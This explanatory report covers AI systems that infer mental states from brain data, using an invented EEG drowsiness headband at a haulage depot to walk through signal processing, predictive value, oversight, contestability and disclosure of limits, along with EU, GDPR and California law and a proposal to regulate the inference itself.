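# Human oversight, the right to contest, and disclosure of limits in decisions based on AI-read brain data

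## From brain signal to decision: how these systems work and what the three safeguards are

A neuro-AI decision system uses an AI model to turn measurements of a person's brain, or other parts of the nervous system, into a claim about that person, which someone then relies on to make a decision. The claim may be that a patient has epilepsy, that an unresponsive patient is conscious, or that a driver is drowsy. Doctors have drawn conclusions from brain recordings for about a century. AI lets software draw them automatically and continuously with fairly cheap equipment, and the uses have spread well beyond hospitals. *TechDispatch on Neurodata* (2024), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), lists diagnosis and treatment alongside employee tracking, recruitment, and monitoring drivers and pilots for drowsiness.

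Three safeguards apply to decisions based on AI-read brain data. Meaningful human oversight means review by someone with the information, time, competence and authority to change the outcome. Contestability means the affected person can, in practice, challenge the data, the inference or the decision and have it corrected. Disclosure of limits means stating what the system infers, on whom its makers tested it, how often it errs and what it cannot show. Curtis's *Safeguarding human agency in the age of neurotechnology* reports that the EU's AI Act requires oversight and transparency for some systems, and that UNESCO's 2025 Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology affirms both as principles. What each safeguard requires in practice depends on how a recording becomes a decision.

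### How the equipment measures brain activity

Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to record the small voltage changes that arise when very many neurons near the brain's surface are active at the same time. Because the skull blurs these voltages, an EEG shows only roughly where activity changes, though it shows when to within milliseconds. Specialists interpret the recording largely by its rhythms, such as the slow waves that dominate deep sleep and the faster ones that accompany waking attention. Mahieu (2025), in *Why EU Policy Must Catch Up to the Neurotechnology Boom*, calls the method crude and unable to read individual thoughts, though able to detect patterns related to focus, fatigue and even emotional states. A hospital cap has about twenty electrodes or more, while most consumer devices have only a few.

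Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks oxygen in the blood rather than electrical activity. The person lies in a scanner. Active neurons draw a larger flow of fresh blood, which lowers the local level of haemoglobin that has given up its oxygen, and the scanner registers the difference a few seconds later. Chandler (2025), in *Inferring Mental States from Brain Data*, points out that this is an imperfect measure of neuronal activity, because blood flow sometimes rises for other reasons and because producing an image takes several rounds of data processing. fMRI is popular in research because it covers the whole brain and involves no ionising radiation, but it is expensive and cannot be worn during everyday activities such as work.

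Implanted electrodes sit on or in the brain. They record electrical activity at much higher resolution than sensors outside the skull, but only from the patch of tissue they touch. They require surgery, so in practice only patients and research volunteers have them.

All of these instruments measure voltages or blood oxygen rather than drowsiness, pain or awareness. According to Chandler, brain data on their surface reveal only the brain's structure and its changing physical properties, and any mental state must be inferred.

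### One recording, step by step

The following example, including its numbers, is invented. A haulage depot gives its drivers an EEG headband that checks for drowsiness at regular intervals, using thirty seconds of signal each time. A supervisor gets an alert when a check is positive.

The software first cleans the thirty seconds of signal, because blinks, a clenched jaw or a loose electrode all produce voltages far larger than those of the brain. EDPS describes typical operations, such as dropping the data from useless electrodes, erasing bad stretches and removing the traces of eye blinks. An engineer decided beforehand how bad a stretch must be before the software discards it. The same engineer made the important choice of what happens when little usable signal remains. The headband can abstain, meaning that it gives no result, or it can compute one from what is left. Removing blinks also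 involves judgement, because slow eyelid closures are themselves a sign of sleepiness. Cleaning may therefore discard useful evidence, but without it the result may mostly reflect eye activity rather than brain activity.

The system then summarises the cleaned signal as a handful of numbers called features, such as the strength of slow rhythms relative to fast ones. A specialist picks the features in older designs, but newer designs use a neural network that finds its own, so people instead choose the recordings it learns from.

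The model is a statistical function that engineers have fitted to past recordings, each paired with a label. The developers had to decide which recordings to label "drowsy". They might have used the volunteers' own sleepiness ratings, slow responses in a button-pressing test, or an expert's opinion of a video. These criteria do not always agree, and the one the developers chose determines what "drowsy" means in the model's output. They also chose whose recordings to use. Chandler notes that accurate decoders are easier to build for a single person than for a group, and a headband for a whole depot has to rely on patterns shared across a group.

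The origin and quality of training recordings vary widely. The Canadian company Interaxon trained a model on about 50,000 hours of recordings from users of its Muse headband, under a privacy policy that did not explicitly mention the practice, according to Mediafax's *Dispozitivele care monitorizează creierul sunt folosite pentru antrenarea AI, fără știrea utilizatorilor*, a Romanian account of an investigation by the journal *Science*. China's medical-device regulator approved a standard in September 2026 for the EEG datasets used in AI-based brain-computer interfaces. It covers collection, processing, labelling, storage and access, and takes effect on 1 September 2027, as etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國發布全球首個AI+腦機接口醫療器械標準，明年9月起實施* (2026) reports. The standard applies to medical devices, so it would not cover a depot's headband unless the maker sold the headband as one.

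For our thirty seconds the model produces a score, say 0.83. That score means an 83% chance that the driver is drowsy only if someone has compared scores with outcomes and found that about 83 in every 100 checks with that score came from drowsy drivers.

The threshold converts the score into a yes or a no. If the provider sets it at 0.7, a score of 0.83 triggers an alert. A lower threshold catches more drowsy drivers but also disturbs more who aren't drowsy. The right threshold depends on how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm, which neuroscience cannot determine. The provider often sets the threshold once for all customers.

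The inference first appears at this step, as a line on the supervisor's screen that reads "Driver 14: drowsy". Someone chose this wording too. "Signal resembles recordings from sleepy volunteers" would be more accurate, but it would make the headbands harder to sell.

The supervisor then decides whether to phone the driver, order a break, or note the alert in the driver's personnel file. The software also keeps the result, so a "drowsy" label can be used in a decision months later, when nobody remembers the state of the electrodes that afternoon.

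UOC's *The EU's AI Act could indirectly regulate emerging neurotechnologies* (2026) notes that brain-computer interfaces can be either open-loop or closed-loop. A closed-loop device reads neural activity and adjusts its own stimulation of the nervous system without waiting for a person. No one can step in between inference and action, so people have to exercise judgement earlier, through the settings, or later, by reviewing the logs.

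### Signal, inference and decision

The signal, the inference and the decision can each be wrong even when the other two are right. The headband may record the signal accurately, but the model may mistake a driver resting with her eyes closed at a loading bay for one falling asleep. Or the model may correctly detect that a driver is drowsy, but the depot may discipline her even though she was parked. In the second case, a complaint about the electrodes would not help her.

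People most often forget the step from signal to inference. Researchers typically put volunteers into a known mental state and record the brain activity that goes with it. A deployed system instead infers the state from the activity, and this reverse inference is risky if other states can produce the same activity. allAfrica's *Could Your Brain Data Be Used Against You?* quotes a report that the UN Secretary-General submitted to the General Assembly in October 2026, which warns against treating brain signals as "direct indicators of thoughts, intentions or truthfulness".

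An inference is also easy to produce. Mahieu describes a workshop exercise in which she records volunteers with a consumer headband while they breathe calmly for a minute and then imagine something painful. She then gives the resulting line graph to ChatGPT, which she says can identify their mental state. This demonstration doesn't measure how often the answer would be wrong, which a supervisor or doctor needs to know.

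Chandler adds that the mental state is often used to infer something else, such as a past event or a future risk. For example, "drowsy at 14:10" may be used as evidence that the driver caused a collision at 14:25. That conclusion needs separate evidence, which the headband does not provide.

The same brain signal can raise different ethical concerns depending on the decision it informs. In March 2026 the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, held a 20-person citizens' jury on neurotechnology. Mondaq's *Beyond Special Category Data* reports that the jurors broadly supported tracking driver fatigue but strongly opposed using neural data to monitor employees' focus. They doubted that anyone could fairly define a "normal" range of brain activity for a diverse workforce, and they worried that flawed data could lead to unfair dismissal. The regulator's report acknowledges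 that the jurors do not represent the country, but their distinction matters in practice because the same headband could be used for both purposes.

### How often the alert is right

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a system flags. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves unflagged. Both describe the system under test conditions. The supervisor has a different question: given that an alert has come up, how likely is it that the driver is drowsy? The answer is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged cases that really are cases, and it depends on how common the condition is (its prevalence):

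PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Suppose the invented headband makes 1,000 checks, 2% of them on drowsy workers, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%.

| | Worker drowsy | Worker not drowsy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headband raises an alert | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Headband raises no alert | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

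The headband raises 67 alerts, of which 18 (27%) are right. The rest flag a worker who is not drowsy, even though both test figures looked excellent. This happens because wakeful checks outnumber drowsy ones by 49 to 1, so a small error rate among the wakeful checks produces more alerts than a high success rate among the drowsy ones.

The provider could truthfully advertise this product as 95% accurate because it gets 949 of the 1,000 checks right, but a headband that never raised an alert would get 980 right.

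Prevalence also explains why honest laboratory results can mislead. If the provider tested the headband on volunteers and kept half of them awake all night, 1,000 checks would include 500 of drowsy people. The same sensitivity and specificity would give 450 correct alerts and 25 false ones, a PPV of 95%. The PPV differs only because the mix of people has changed. Sensitivity and specificity may also be lower outside the laboratory. EDPS cautions that laboratory studies of neurotechnology are always limited in how widely they apply and how accurate they are, even when the results look good enough for the intended use.

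A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more drowsy workers. Suppose it cuts sensitivity to 70% and raises specificity to 99%. The headband then raises about 24 alerts, 14 of them correct, and the PPV rises to 59%. It also misses six drowsy workers instead of two. Whether this is an improvement depends on the job, because a missed alert is more dangerous when the worker is driving a lorry than when they are checking invoices.

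The totals also don't show how errors are distributed among workers. If the 1,000 checks come from 50 workers with 20 checks each, the 49 false alerts may fall mostly on three or four whose normal brain rhythms resemble the patterns the model classifies as drowsy, making them look chronically tired to the depot.

### What each safeguard is there to catch

Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking* separates substantive fairness, which includes accuracy, reliability and non-discrimination, from procedural fairness, which requires at least transparency, due process, consistency, human oversight and a right to an explanation. The three safeguards are procedural. They do not improve the model, so a depot with flawless procedures would still receive 49 false alerts, but they can reduce the number of those alerts that harm someone.

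Human oversight is meant to stop a wrong output from determining a decision when other evidence would have exposed the error. The supervisor can phone the driver and listen to how she sounds, or check whether the lorry is moving. This works only if the supervisor is free to disregard the alert and actually checks. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output against other evidence or without seeking any, makes supervisors less likely to check, even when the rules allow them to disregard the alert.

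Contestability deals with errors that the reviewer missed or could not have seen. The driver knows that the headband slipped, that she was parked, or that she takes a medicine that slows her brain rhythms. She is also most likely to notice that the system flags her every day. And she can still contest the alert after the reviewer has moved on and it has been filed.

Disclosure of limits addresses cases in which conscientious people read too much into a result, one small step at a time. For example, a model's output for a driver resembles its output for sleepy volunteers, so the screen reads "drowsy". The supervisor takes that to mean "unfit to drive", and the personnel department takes it to mean "careless". A clear statement of what the provider tested, and on whom, gives each of them a reason to stop before drawing a further conclusion.

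The reviewer, here the supervisor, and the driver both depend on that statement. If the supervisor does not know that only 27% of alerts are right, she will reasonably assume that a device sold for this purpose is usually right, and she will treat the driver's protests as what a tired person would say. If she does know, she will treat an alert as a reason to check on the driver, not as a finding against him.

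The driver's position is worse. Chandler observes that drowsy people may not notice that they are drowsy, so the driver's statement that she felt fine settles little, even if it is true. To contest the inference effectively, she needs to know the system's error rates, which groups the provider tested it on, and the quality of her own recording that afternoon. Without this information, she has a right to challenge the inference but no good evidence to support her case.

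Disclosure also depends on human oversight and the right to contest. The provider's figures come from its own tests. Reviewers' records of false alerts and records of workers' successful challenges are among the few sources of error rates from real use. A depot that doesn't keep these records will rely on laboratory figures for as long as it uses the product.

These safeguards work better for false alarms than for misses. Nobody reviews or contests an alert that never came up, so the two drowsy workers the headband missed go unnoticed unless the depot looks for them by some other means. A miss in a drowsiness system can lead to an accident. In a system that looks for signs of consciousness, a miss means that doctors believe a conscious patient is unconscious, and the patient cannot complain.

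### The European Group on Ethics statement

On 8 September 2026 the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (EGE), an independent body that advises the European Commission, issued the Ethics Advice Mechanism statement *Governing neuro-AI*. It defines neuro-AI systems as those that combine AI with neurotechnologies to monitor, interpret or interact with neural activity and cognitive processes. The group argues that these systems differ from conventional digital systems because they could infer hidden mental states, adapt to the user, personalise influence and shape thinking through continuous feedback. It concedes that many of these capabilities "remain unevenly developed", and it wants governance to be proportionate to both present and plausible future capabilities.

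The group is mainly concerned with infrastructure, meaning the devices, data pipelines, models, cloud services and business practices that organisations use to collect and reuse brain data. In the headband example, one company may have built the sensor, another trained the model and a third hosted the data. This matters for the safeguards because the supervisor who receives an alert cannot see the earlier choices about labels and thresholds.

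ERA Portal Austria's *Experts call for a new approach to Neuro-AI governance* (2026) summarises the five recommendations. They ask for:

- stronger protection of neural data, and of inferences from them, under EU data protection law
- responsible development of neuro-AI, including brain foundation models, which are large models that developers train on pooled brain recordings and then adapt to many tasks
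- protection of individuals' rights where others use neural data and inferences in consequential contexts
- public-interest capacity in Europe to govern the infrastructure
- a targeted check of whether the existing EU rules fit these systems

The third item bears most directly on decisions about people. According to ERA Portal Austria, the group wants individuals to be protected against "disproportionate control" when others use their brain data, or conclusions drawn from those data, in settings where the consequences are serious. The item states this aim but doesn't specify a reviewer, a route of appeal or a duty to publish error rates. The aim also covers more than error. A headband that was always right could still give an employer disproportionate control over its drivers, and none of the three safeguards would address this, because there would be no mistake to find. Whether the depot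 should monitor brains at all needs to be settled before anyone designs a review process.

The first recommendation is also relevant here because it would extend protection from the recording to the conclusions drawn from it. Definitions differ on whether those conclusions count as neurodata. EDPS already includes inferences based directly on brain data, such as emotional cues or preferences. Under that definition, the word "drowsy" in a driver's file deserves the same care as the voltage recordings it was inferred from.

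## Checking whether the use is allowed and which duties apply

A depot that wants its drivers to wear the headband should check whether this is allowed before it writes any review procedure, because carefully reviewing each alert does not make a prohibited use lawful. The answer depends mostly on what the system infers, what data it uses, who uses it on whom, what decision it is used for, and which jurisdiction applies.

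It helps to answer the questions in that order. At the invented depot, the software infers drowsiness from EEG, the employer uses it on its own drivers, an alert leads to a phone call or an enforced break, and the depot is in, say, the Netherlands. Changing any one of these answers can change the legal result. If a software update adds a score for anger, EU law bans the new feature. If the alerts start to count in performance reviews, the headband probably becomes a "high-risk" system in the EU, even though the device is unchanged. If the depot is in California, recording EEG is enough to bring the headband under a ban, whatever the software infers.

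### The EU ban on inferring emotions at work

Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's original prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The European Commission explains how it interprets them in its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The guidelines do not bind the courts, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the article means.

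According to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, the guidelines apply the ban to employers who use a system as well as companies that sell it, and include virtual workplaces. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices* adds that the ban covers recruitment. It prohibits a call centre from tracking its employees' anger through their voices, but does not apply to tracking customers' anger.

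The ban on inferring emotions does not cover physical states such as pain and fatigue, so the depot's headband doesn't need the safety exception. Freshfields lists anger, happiness, sadness, fear, surprise and disgust as emotions under the guidelines, which also extend the ban to inferring intentions. Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025) gives an example almost identical to the depot's case, a system that infers a professional driver's fatigue to alert the driver and avoid accidents.

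**Attention** is harder to classify because it is neither on Freshfields' list of emotions nor a bodily state like pain. A provider could argue that a focus score describes thinking rather than feeling. That argument fails if the developers trained the model on recordings labelled "interested" and "bored", since the labels determine what the output means. An employer who wants focus scores should assume that the ban applies unless the provider can use the labels to show that it does not.

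**EEG as biometric data.** The guidelines limit the ban to systems that use biometric data, so inferring emotions from written text falls outside it, according to Lewis Silkin. Horiuchi (2026) points out in *Governing Mental-State Inference* that Article 5(1)(f) contains no such limit. The Commission takes it from the Act's separate definition of an emotion recognition system. The Act defines biometric data as personal data that result from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Unlike the definition in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), this one does not require that the data can identify the person. An EEG measures a physiological characteristic, so a recording tied to a known driver fits the wording. Excluding EEG would also be odd, because the ban would then cover inferring emotions from webcam images but not from electrodes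 on the scalp.

According to Lewis Silkin, the exception applies where the employer deploys the system solely for medical or safety reasons. The depot might add panic detection so that a dispatcher can guide a frightened driver into a lay-by. If managers later use the same scores to decide who gets the difficult routes, safety is no longer the only reason, and the depot loses the exception.

The ban has little bearing on clinical care, because a hospital that reads a patient's EEG is not monitoring a worker. It can apply if the hospital uses the equipment on its nurses, since the hospital is then acting as an employer.

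### Two routes to high-risk status

A system that is not banned may still be high-risk, in which case most of the Act's duties apply, including human oversight under Article 14 and information for deployers under Article 13. A system can be high-risk because of how it is used or because of the product it is part of.

Under Article 6(2), a system can count as high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III. The employment entry includes systems for recruitment, promotion and dismissal, and for monitoring and evaluating workers' performance and behaviour. Emotion recognition is listed separately, so an emotion recognition system allowed under the ban's safety exception still carries high-risk duties. A headband used to compile a monthly alertness ranking is clearly evaluating workers, though one that only wakes a driver up arguably is not.

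Providers can opt out of the list under Article 6(3) if their system poses no significant risk of harm. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act this summer, simplifies registration for these systems but still requires providers to document their reasoning before marketing the product. Providers cannot opt out if their system profiles people, and it would be hard to argue that a system that keeps a record of each driver's alertness does not profile them.

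The product route, set out in Article 6(1) and Annex I, covers an AI system that is itself a regulated product, or a safety component of one, where the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. Medical devices are the important case, because software that detects seizures in a hospital EEG is usually itself a medical device.

Under the amended Act, the provider's stated purpose determines whether a component has a safety function. An AI system has one if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. User assistance, convenience and performance optimisation do not count. A company that sells a cab sensor for "driver performance" can therefore avoid high-risk classification by this route, although the depot's use of the sensor may still bring it under Annex III.

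The amending regulation moved machinery to the part of Annex I where sectoral law applies in place of most of the AI Act, so the rules for a drowsiness detector built into a crane will come from the machinery regulation. The Commission must add matching requirements to that regulation that apply by 2 August 2028.

According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the amending regulation, 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026. The calendar is now as follows.

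| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Ban on inferring emotions at work and in education |
| 2 August 2026 | Provisions without a date of their own |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk requirements for uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk requirements for products under Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

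The legislators postponed the high-risk dates because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They also clarified a grace period, which matters more to a buyer than the dates. If a provider lawfully placed a single unit of a model on the market before the relevant date, it may keep selling new units of that model without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A depot could therefore buy a new headband in 2029 that no AI Act oversight duty covers. A buyer can ask the provider when it sold the first unit and when it last changed the design. The grace period does not affect the ban on inferring emotions.

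### Neural data under the GDPR

The GDPR already applies. Article 9 prohibits processing special categories of data, such as data about health, religion or political opinions, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. Neural data are not a listed category. Horiuchi explains that whether Article 9 protects them depends on what they reveal, and that the protection can extend to data that reveal a listed category only indirectly.

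The label "epileptic" is plainly health information, but "drowsy" is less clear. Alerts from one afternoon reveal little, but six months of them may point to a sleep disorder, and the underlying recordings may contain signs of illness that the depot never looked for. Treating both the recordings and the alerts as health data from the start would be prudent. Article 9 covers biometric data only if someone processes them to identify a person, so the same EEG can count as biometric data under the AI Act but not under Article 9.

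The European Group on Ethics wants stronger protection for neural data and inferences, whatever they reveal, because current protection depends on their content. A score for poor concentration can end a career without revealing anything about health. The GDPR's general rules on purpose, transparency and profiling still apply to that score, and Article 22 may also apply if no person takes part in the decision.

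### California's AB 1883

California's governor signed AB 1883 on 30 September 2026. The act sets no starting date, so under the state's general rule it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), bars employers from using a workplace surveillance tool with AI to recognise, infer or predict an employee's emotional state, or to collect neural data. It defines neural data as information generated by measuring the activity of the employee's central or peripheral nervous system, excluding anything inferred from non-neural information.

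A Californian depot cannot rely on the Commission's distinction between fatigue and emotion, because collecting the EEG is enough to trigger the ban in section 1581(a). Whether the depot may use the headband depends on section 1581(b), which leaves employers free to use a surveillance tool for safety, "or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications in subdivision (a)".

Published summaries differ on this sentence. HR Dive reports that the law permits such tools for safety. The official digest printed above the act describes only one exemption, for work under federal aviation, defence and similar requirements, and does not mention safety.

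The wording favours the safety exemption. If the final condition ("if it does not meet...") applies only to "otherwise", an employer may use a tool for safety, and may use a tool for any other purpose if it falls outside the ban. If the condition applies to both halves of the sentence, even a safety tool must not collect neural data. This second reading would leave the sentence with no effect, because the act never prohibited tools that fall outside the ban, and courts usually avoid such readings.

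The drafting history supports the same conclusion. CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) shows that an earlier version of the bill allowed safety tools only if they did not use AI to make inferences from neural data, among other things. Legislators replaced that condition with the present wording. They could have left it in if they had wanted to keep neural data out of safety tools.

The digests provide one piece of evidence for a narrower view. The digest for the version that dropped the condition described use "to ensure safety" as exempt, and the next digest omitted those words although section 1581(b) had not changed. This evidence is weak because a digest is a summary and not the law, but a cautious employer should know that the Labor Commissioner could take that view.

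On the better reading, a Californian depot may use the headband to prevent accidents. That permission covers the phone call and the enforced break, but not obviously a disciplinary file, and certainly not a productivity ranking. The act does not require a safety tool to be accurate, or a person to check its alerts. *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* summarises a separate bill that the legislature passed, SB 947, on human corroboration of automated discipline.

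Late amendments narrowed the act in other ways. An earlier version covered independent contractors and any AI tool capable of collecting neural data. The enacted version covers only employees and tools that an employer uses to collect such data, so earbuds with an idle EEG sensor do not violate it. Legislators also removed a clause that would have let workers sue for damages. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $500 per violation. One line still mentions an employee recovering the penalty, but it's unclear how an employee would do so.

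Comparing the two bans on the same set of uses shows how differently they work.

| Use on employees | EU ban, as the Commission reads it | AB 1883, on its wording |
|---|---|---|
| EEG alert for a drowsy driver | Not covered | Permitted for safety, on the better reading |
| Webcam alert for a drowsy driver | Not covered | Not covered |
| EEG focus score for office staff | Uncertain | Prohibited |
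| Webcam score for anger | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| AI reading of staff emails for mood | Not covered | Prohibited |

### Other definitions, and texts that do not bind

Several US states also define neural data in privacy statutes, which give consumers rights over sensitive information rather than banning a practice. California's SB 1223 (2024) uses nearly the same definition as AB 1883. Colorado's HB24-1058 (2024) covers measurements of the central or peripheral nervous system that a device can process, but only as a type of "biological data", which Horiuchi notes is limited to data used or intended for identification. A headband that checks whether a known driver is tired doesn't identify anyone, so its recordings may not qualify. Connecticut's SB 1295 (2025) covers only the central nervous system, which excludes a wristband that reads nerve signals in the arm. A company that operates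 in all three states could therefore hold a recording that counts as sensitive in one state but not in another.

UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, adopted in November 2025, goes further than any of these statutes, but it isn't binding. In Horiuchi's account, paragraph 17 applies the same ethical principles to neural, indirect neural and non-neural data wherever they allow inferences about mental states. Paragraph 83 recommends risk-based, tiered regulation. Paragraphs 85 and 86 recommend that states consider treating all such data as sensitive, and address companies that require people to hand it over to get goods or services. The same concern applies to work, because a driver who must wear the headband or give up her shifts has little choice. The Recommendation does not specify who must do what, or what remedy a person has. The OECD's 2019 Recommendation on responsible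 innovation in neurotechnology isn't binding on governments either.

### Horiuchi's case for regulating the inference

Horiuchi, an education researcher at Rikkyo University in Tokyo, thinks rules tied to neural data focus on the wrong thing. In his central example, an employer receives scores that classify two job applicants as emotionally unstable. One score comes from a wearable that records neural signals, the other from the applicant's writing and old online posts. Everything else is identical, including the accuracy, the employer and the decision. A statute about neural data protects only the first applicant, though both lose the job for the same reason.

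He proposes that duties should begin whenever technology produces a claim about how an identifiable person thinks, feels, attends or intends, and someone treats that claim as evidence. The source of the data does not matter at this stage, and a provider cannot avoid the rule by calling the output "engagement" or "risk". A heart-rate reading is not covered until someone presents it as a sign of anxiety. The duties apply whether or not the claim is true, so an applicant can challenge being labelled "unstable" without conceding that the system measured anything.

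The data's source becomes relevant later. Horiuchi varies the neural case by adding surgery, then close integration of the device with the body, then a closed loop that acts on the person. Each variation adds duties, such as removal requirements for an implant or an emergency stop for a closed loop. Neural data thus get more protection where they pose more danger, not merely because they come from a nervous system.

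The answers to seven yes-or-no questions then place each use in one of three tiers. The questions are whether the rule applies, whether a closed-loop device intervenes without consent, whether the inference is hidden, whether it is used in a major decision, whether the person would lose something important by refusing, whether there is a special vulnerability or continuous monitoring, and whether a serious error would be hard to reverse.

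- **Tier 1** is the baseline, for example a mood app that someone chooses to use and that keeps the results on the phone. The provider must explain what the app infers and let the user delete the data.
- **Tier 2** covers invasive or continuous monitoring and vulnerable users. It adds testing on subgroups, a route to correction or a second review, and limits on reuse.
- **Tier 3** covers major decisions, costly refusal, and serious errors that are hard to reverse. It adds validation for the actual use, independent review, and, where an institution decides, a reviewer with authority to depart from the result.

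Some uses are presumptively prohibited and are not assigned a tier. One is closed-loop intervention without consent that can materially override a person's body, treatment or choices. Another is the use of hidden or coerced inferences about a core attribute, such as mental health or political commitment, for a major decision or for manipulation.

If "drowsy" counts as a claim about attention, the depot's headband is in at least Tier 2 because it monitors the driver continuously. It moves to Tier 3 if she would lose her job for refusing to wear it, or if the depot uses the alerts to decide who keeps their job. This result seems sensible, and it reflects what the depot does much better than a definition of neural data could.

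Horiuchi places both job applicants in Tier 3. But emotional instability seems very close to a mental-health attribute, and an applicant who refuses the assessment presumably loses the job. If both points are right, his own rules lead to a presumptive prohibition instead. The most important boundary in the scheme therefore depends on terms that competent lawyers could apply differently, such as "core attribute" and "substantial disadvantage".

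Horiuchi anticipates part of this. He accepts that the tiers are a provisional legal design that has not been empirically validated. He also replies to four other objections, including the fear that the law would make weak science look officially approved. He answers that coverage creates a duty to justify the claim or exclude it. He points to the added duties for implants and closed loops in reply to those who consider neural data unique. He agrees with those who think existing law is enough to the extent that his scheme should add nothing where that law already imposes a duty.

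The remaining objection, which Horiuchi considers the most serious, is that regulators could target harmful acts, such as manipulation or unfair dismissal, and leave inferences alone. He concedes that this works where the law can define the harmful act directly. But he replies that a score can circulate for years before anyone acts on it, and by then nobody may know how the system produced it. He therefore wants a record of the task, the calibration and the person's cooperation to be kept with the score. His argument is persuasive for a label such as "drowsy" in a personnel file.

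### Prohibit, permit or rely on existing law

Supporters of outright bans object to both intrusion and weak science. A California Assembly analysis of an earlier AB 1883 describes the practices it targeted as "particularly invasive and scientifically questionable". Better testing might fix the science, but it would worsen the intrusion, because an employer could use accurate readings of workers' feelings to pressure them more effectively. Horiuchi makes the same distinction between harm from error and harm from success. Review and appeal mainly address error, so only a ban or a real freedom to refuse will answer the objection to intrusion.

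The weakness of bans is that people will work around their boundaries. The European Commission interprets the EU's ban as not covering the analysis of emails. AB 1883 prohibits using EEG to score focus but permits using a webcam to measure it, as long as the webcam is not used to infer emotions. Bans can also prevent uses that save lives, which is why both laws allow some uses for safety.

Permission with safeguards suits those uses better. Refusing the technology also harms people, because an undetected drowsy driver may kill someone and a patient with undetected seizures goes untreated. But this approach depends on competent reviewers and working appeals. Horiuchi himself warns that a jurisdiction unable to provide competent review should not authorise a higher-risk practice merely because it has a decision tree.

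The case for relying on existing law is strongest in Europe, where the GDPR already covers every recording and every inference about an identifiable person. But its stronger protections apply only under certain conditions, such as when the data belongs to a listed category or a decision is made without human involvement, and an employer can arrange to avoid those conditions. A new constitutional right does not obviously fix this. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it, but Horiuchi observes that the amendment contains no operational rules. It may guide courts and later legislation, but it does not specify what a depot must disclose to a driver.

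Employers should not score workers' emotions or focus, because workers can seldom refuse freely and no review process removes the intrusion. Fatigue alerts and clinical inferences should be allowed with safeguards. The UK citizens' jury similarly accepted fatigue tracking and opposed the monitoring of focus. New neurorights are the least urgent of the proposals, at least where general data protection law exists. These conclusions rest on arguments rather than results, since AB 1883 has not taken effect and the EU's high-risk requirements are more than a year away.

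An employer who relies on the exemption for uses "to ensure safety" should be able to show that the device works. A headband that cannot tell a drowsy driver from one resting her eyes does little to make driving safer.

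## Testing what the brain signal can support

A headband maker can truthfully report impressive results that leave the depot's question open. The depot needs to know whether an alert about one of its own drivers, on an ordinary shift, is good evidence that she is drowsy. An inference of this kind should pass six tests before anyone relies on it:

1. The provider has defined the state that the system claims to detect.
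2. The labels on the training recordings track that state.
3. The system works on people whose recordings the developers never used.
4. It works on other days and with other devices.
5. It works for each group of people who will wear it.
6. It adds something to simpler measures.

The order of the tests matters because passing a later one doesn't make up for failing an earlier one. For example, high accuracy on new people is meaningless if the labels were wrong.

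### A defined target and a defensible label

"Drowsy" could mean that a driver is about to fall asleep, that she is reacting slowly, or that she has slept too little this week. These often occur together, but a driver who slept badly can still brake on time. The depot mostly cares about slow reactions, so a usable definition might be "will take at least twice her usual time to respond to a brake light within the next minute". Without a definition this specific, the error rates are meaningless because nobody can say whether an alert was false.

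A laboratory may also fail to reproduce the state as it occurs in ordinary life. Chandler asks whether brain activity from volunteers who misremember a word in an experiment helps identify an eyewitness's false memory, and whether a volunteer has the same motive to deceive as a suspect under interrogation. Similarly, a volunteer fighting off sleep in a quiet room may not be representative of a drowsy driver in traffic.

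The label a model is tested against should come from something other than the brain signal, or the test is circular. Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, used recordings from a memory clinic where a panel of specialists had diagnosed dementia from cognitive tests, medical history and laboratory results. Those diagnoses are defensible labels because the panel did not use the EEG. However, the 49 patients with dementia were on average ten years older than the 49 comparison patients, who complained of memory problems but showed no measurable impairment. A model could therefore separate the two groups by detecting age rather than dementia.

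### Reverse inference

Even with a clear definition and sound labels, identifying a mental state requires reasoning backwards from brain activity. The psychologist Russell Poldrack analysed this problem in a 2006 paper on brain imaging. According to Horiuchi's summary, activity in a brain region can make it more probable that a particular mental process is under way, but does not prove it. The size of the increase depends on how selective the activity is and how probable the process was beforehand. Chandler compares this to seeing someone smile, which does not establish amusement on its own because people also smile under stress.

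Bayes' rule can be used to calculate the probability of the state given the observed brain activity. The earlier formula for positive predictive value applies the same rule to alerts. Here the activity replaces the alert, and the probability of the state beforehand replaces prevalence.

Suppose a pattern appears in 80% of anxious people and 40% of people who are not anxious, and half of all people tested are anxious. Out of 100 people, 40 of the 50 who are anxious show the pattern, and so do 20 of the 50 who are not. So 40 of the 60 people with the pattern are anxious, and seeing the pattern raises the probability of anxiety from 50% to only 67%. The 80% figure alone can therefore make the pattern sound like stronger evidence than it is.

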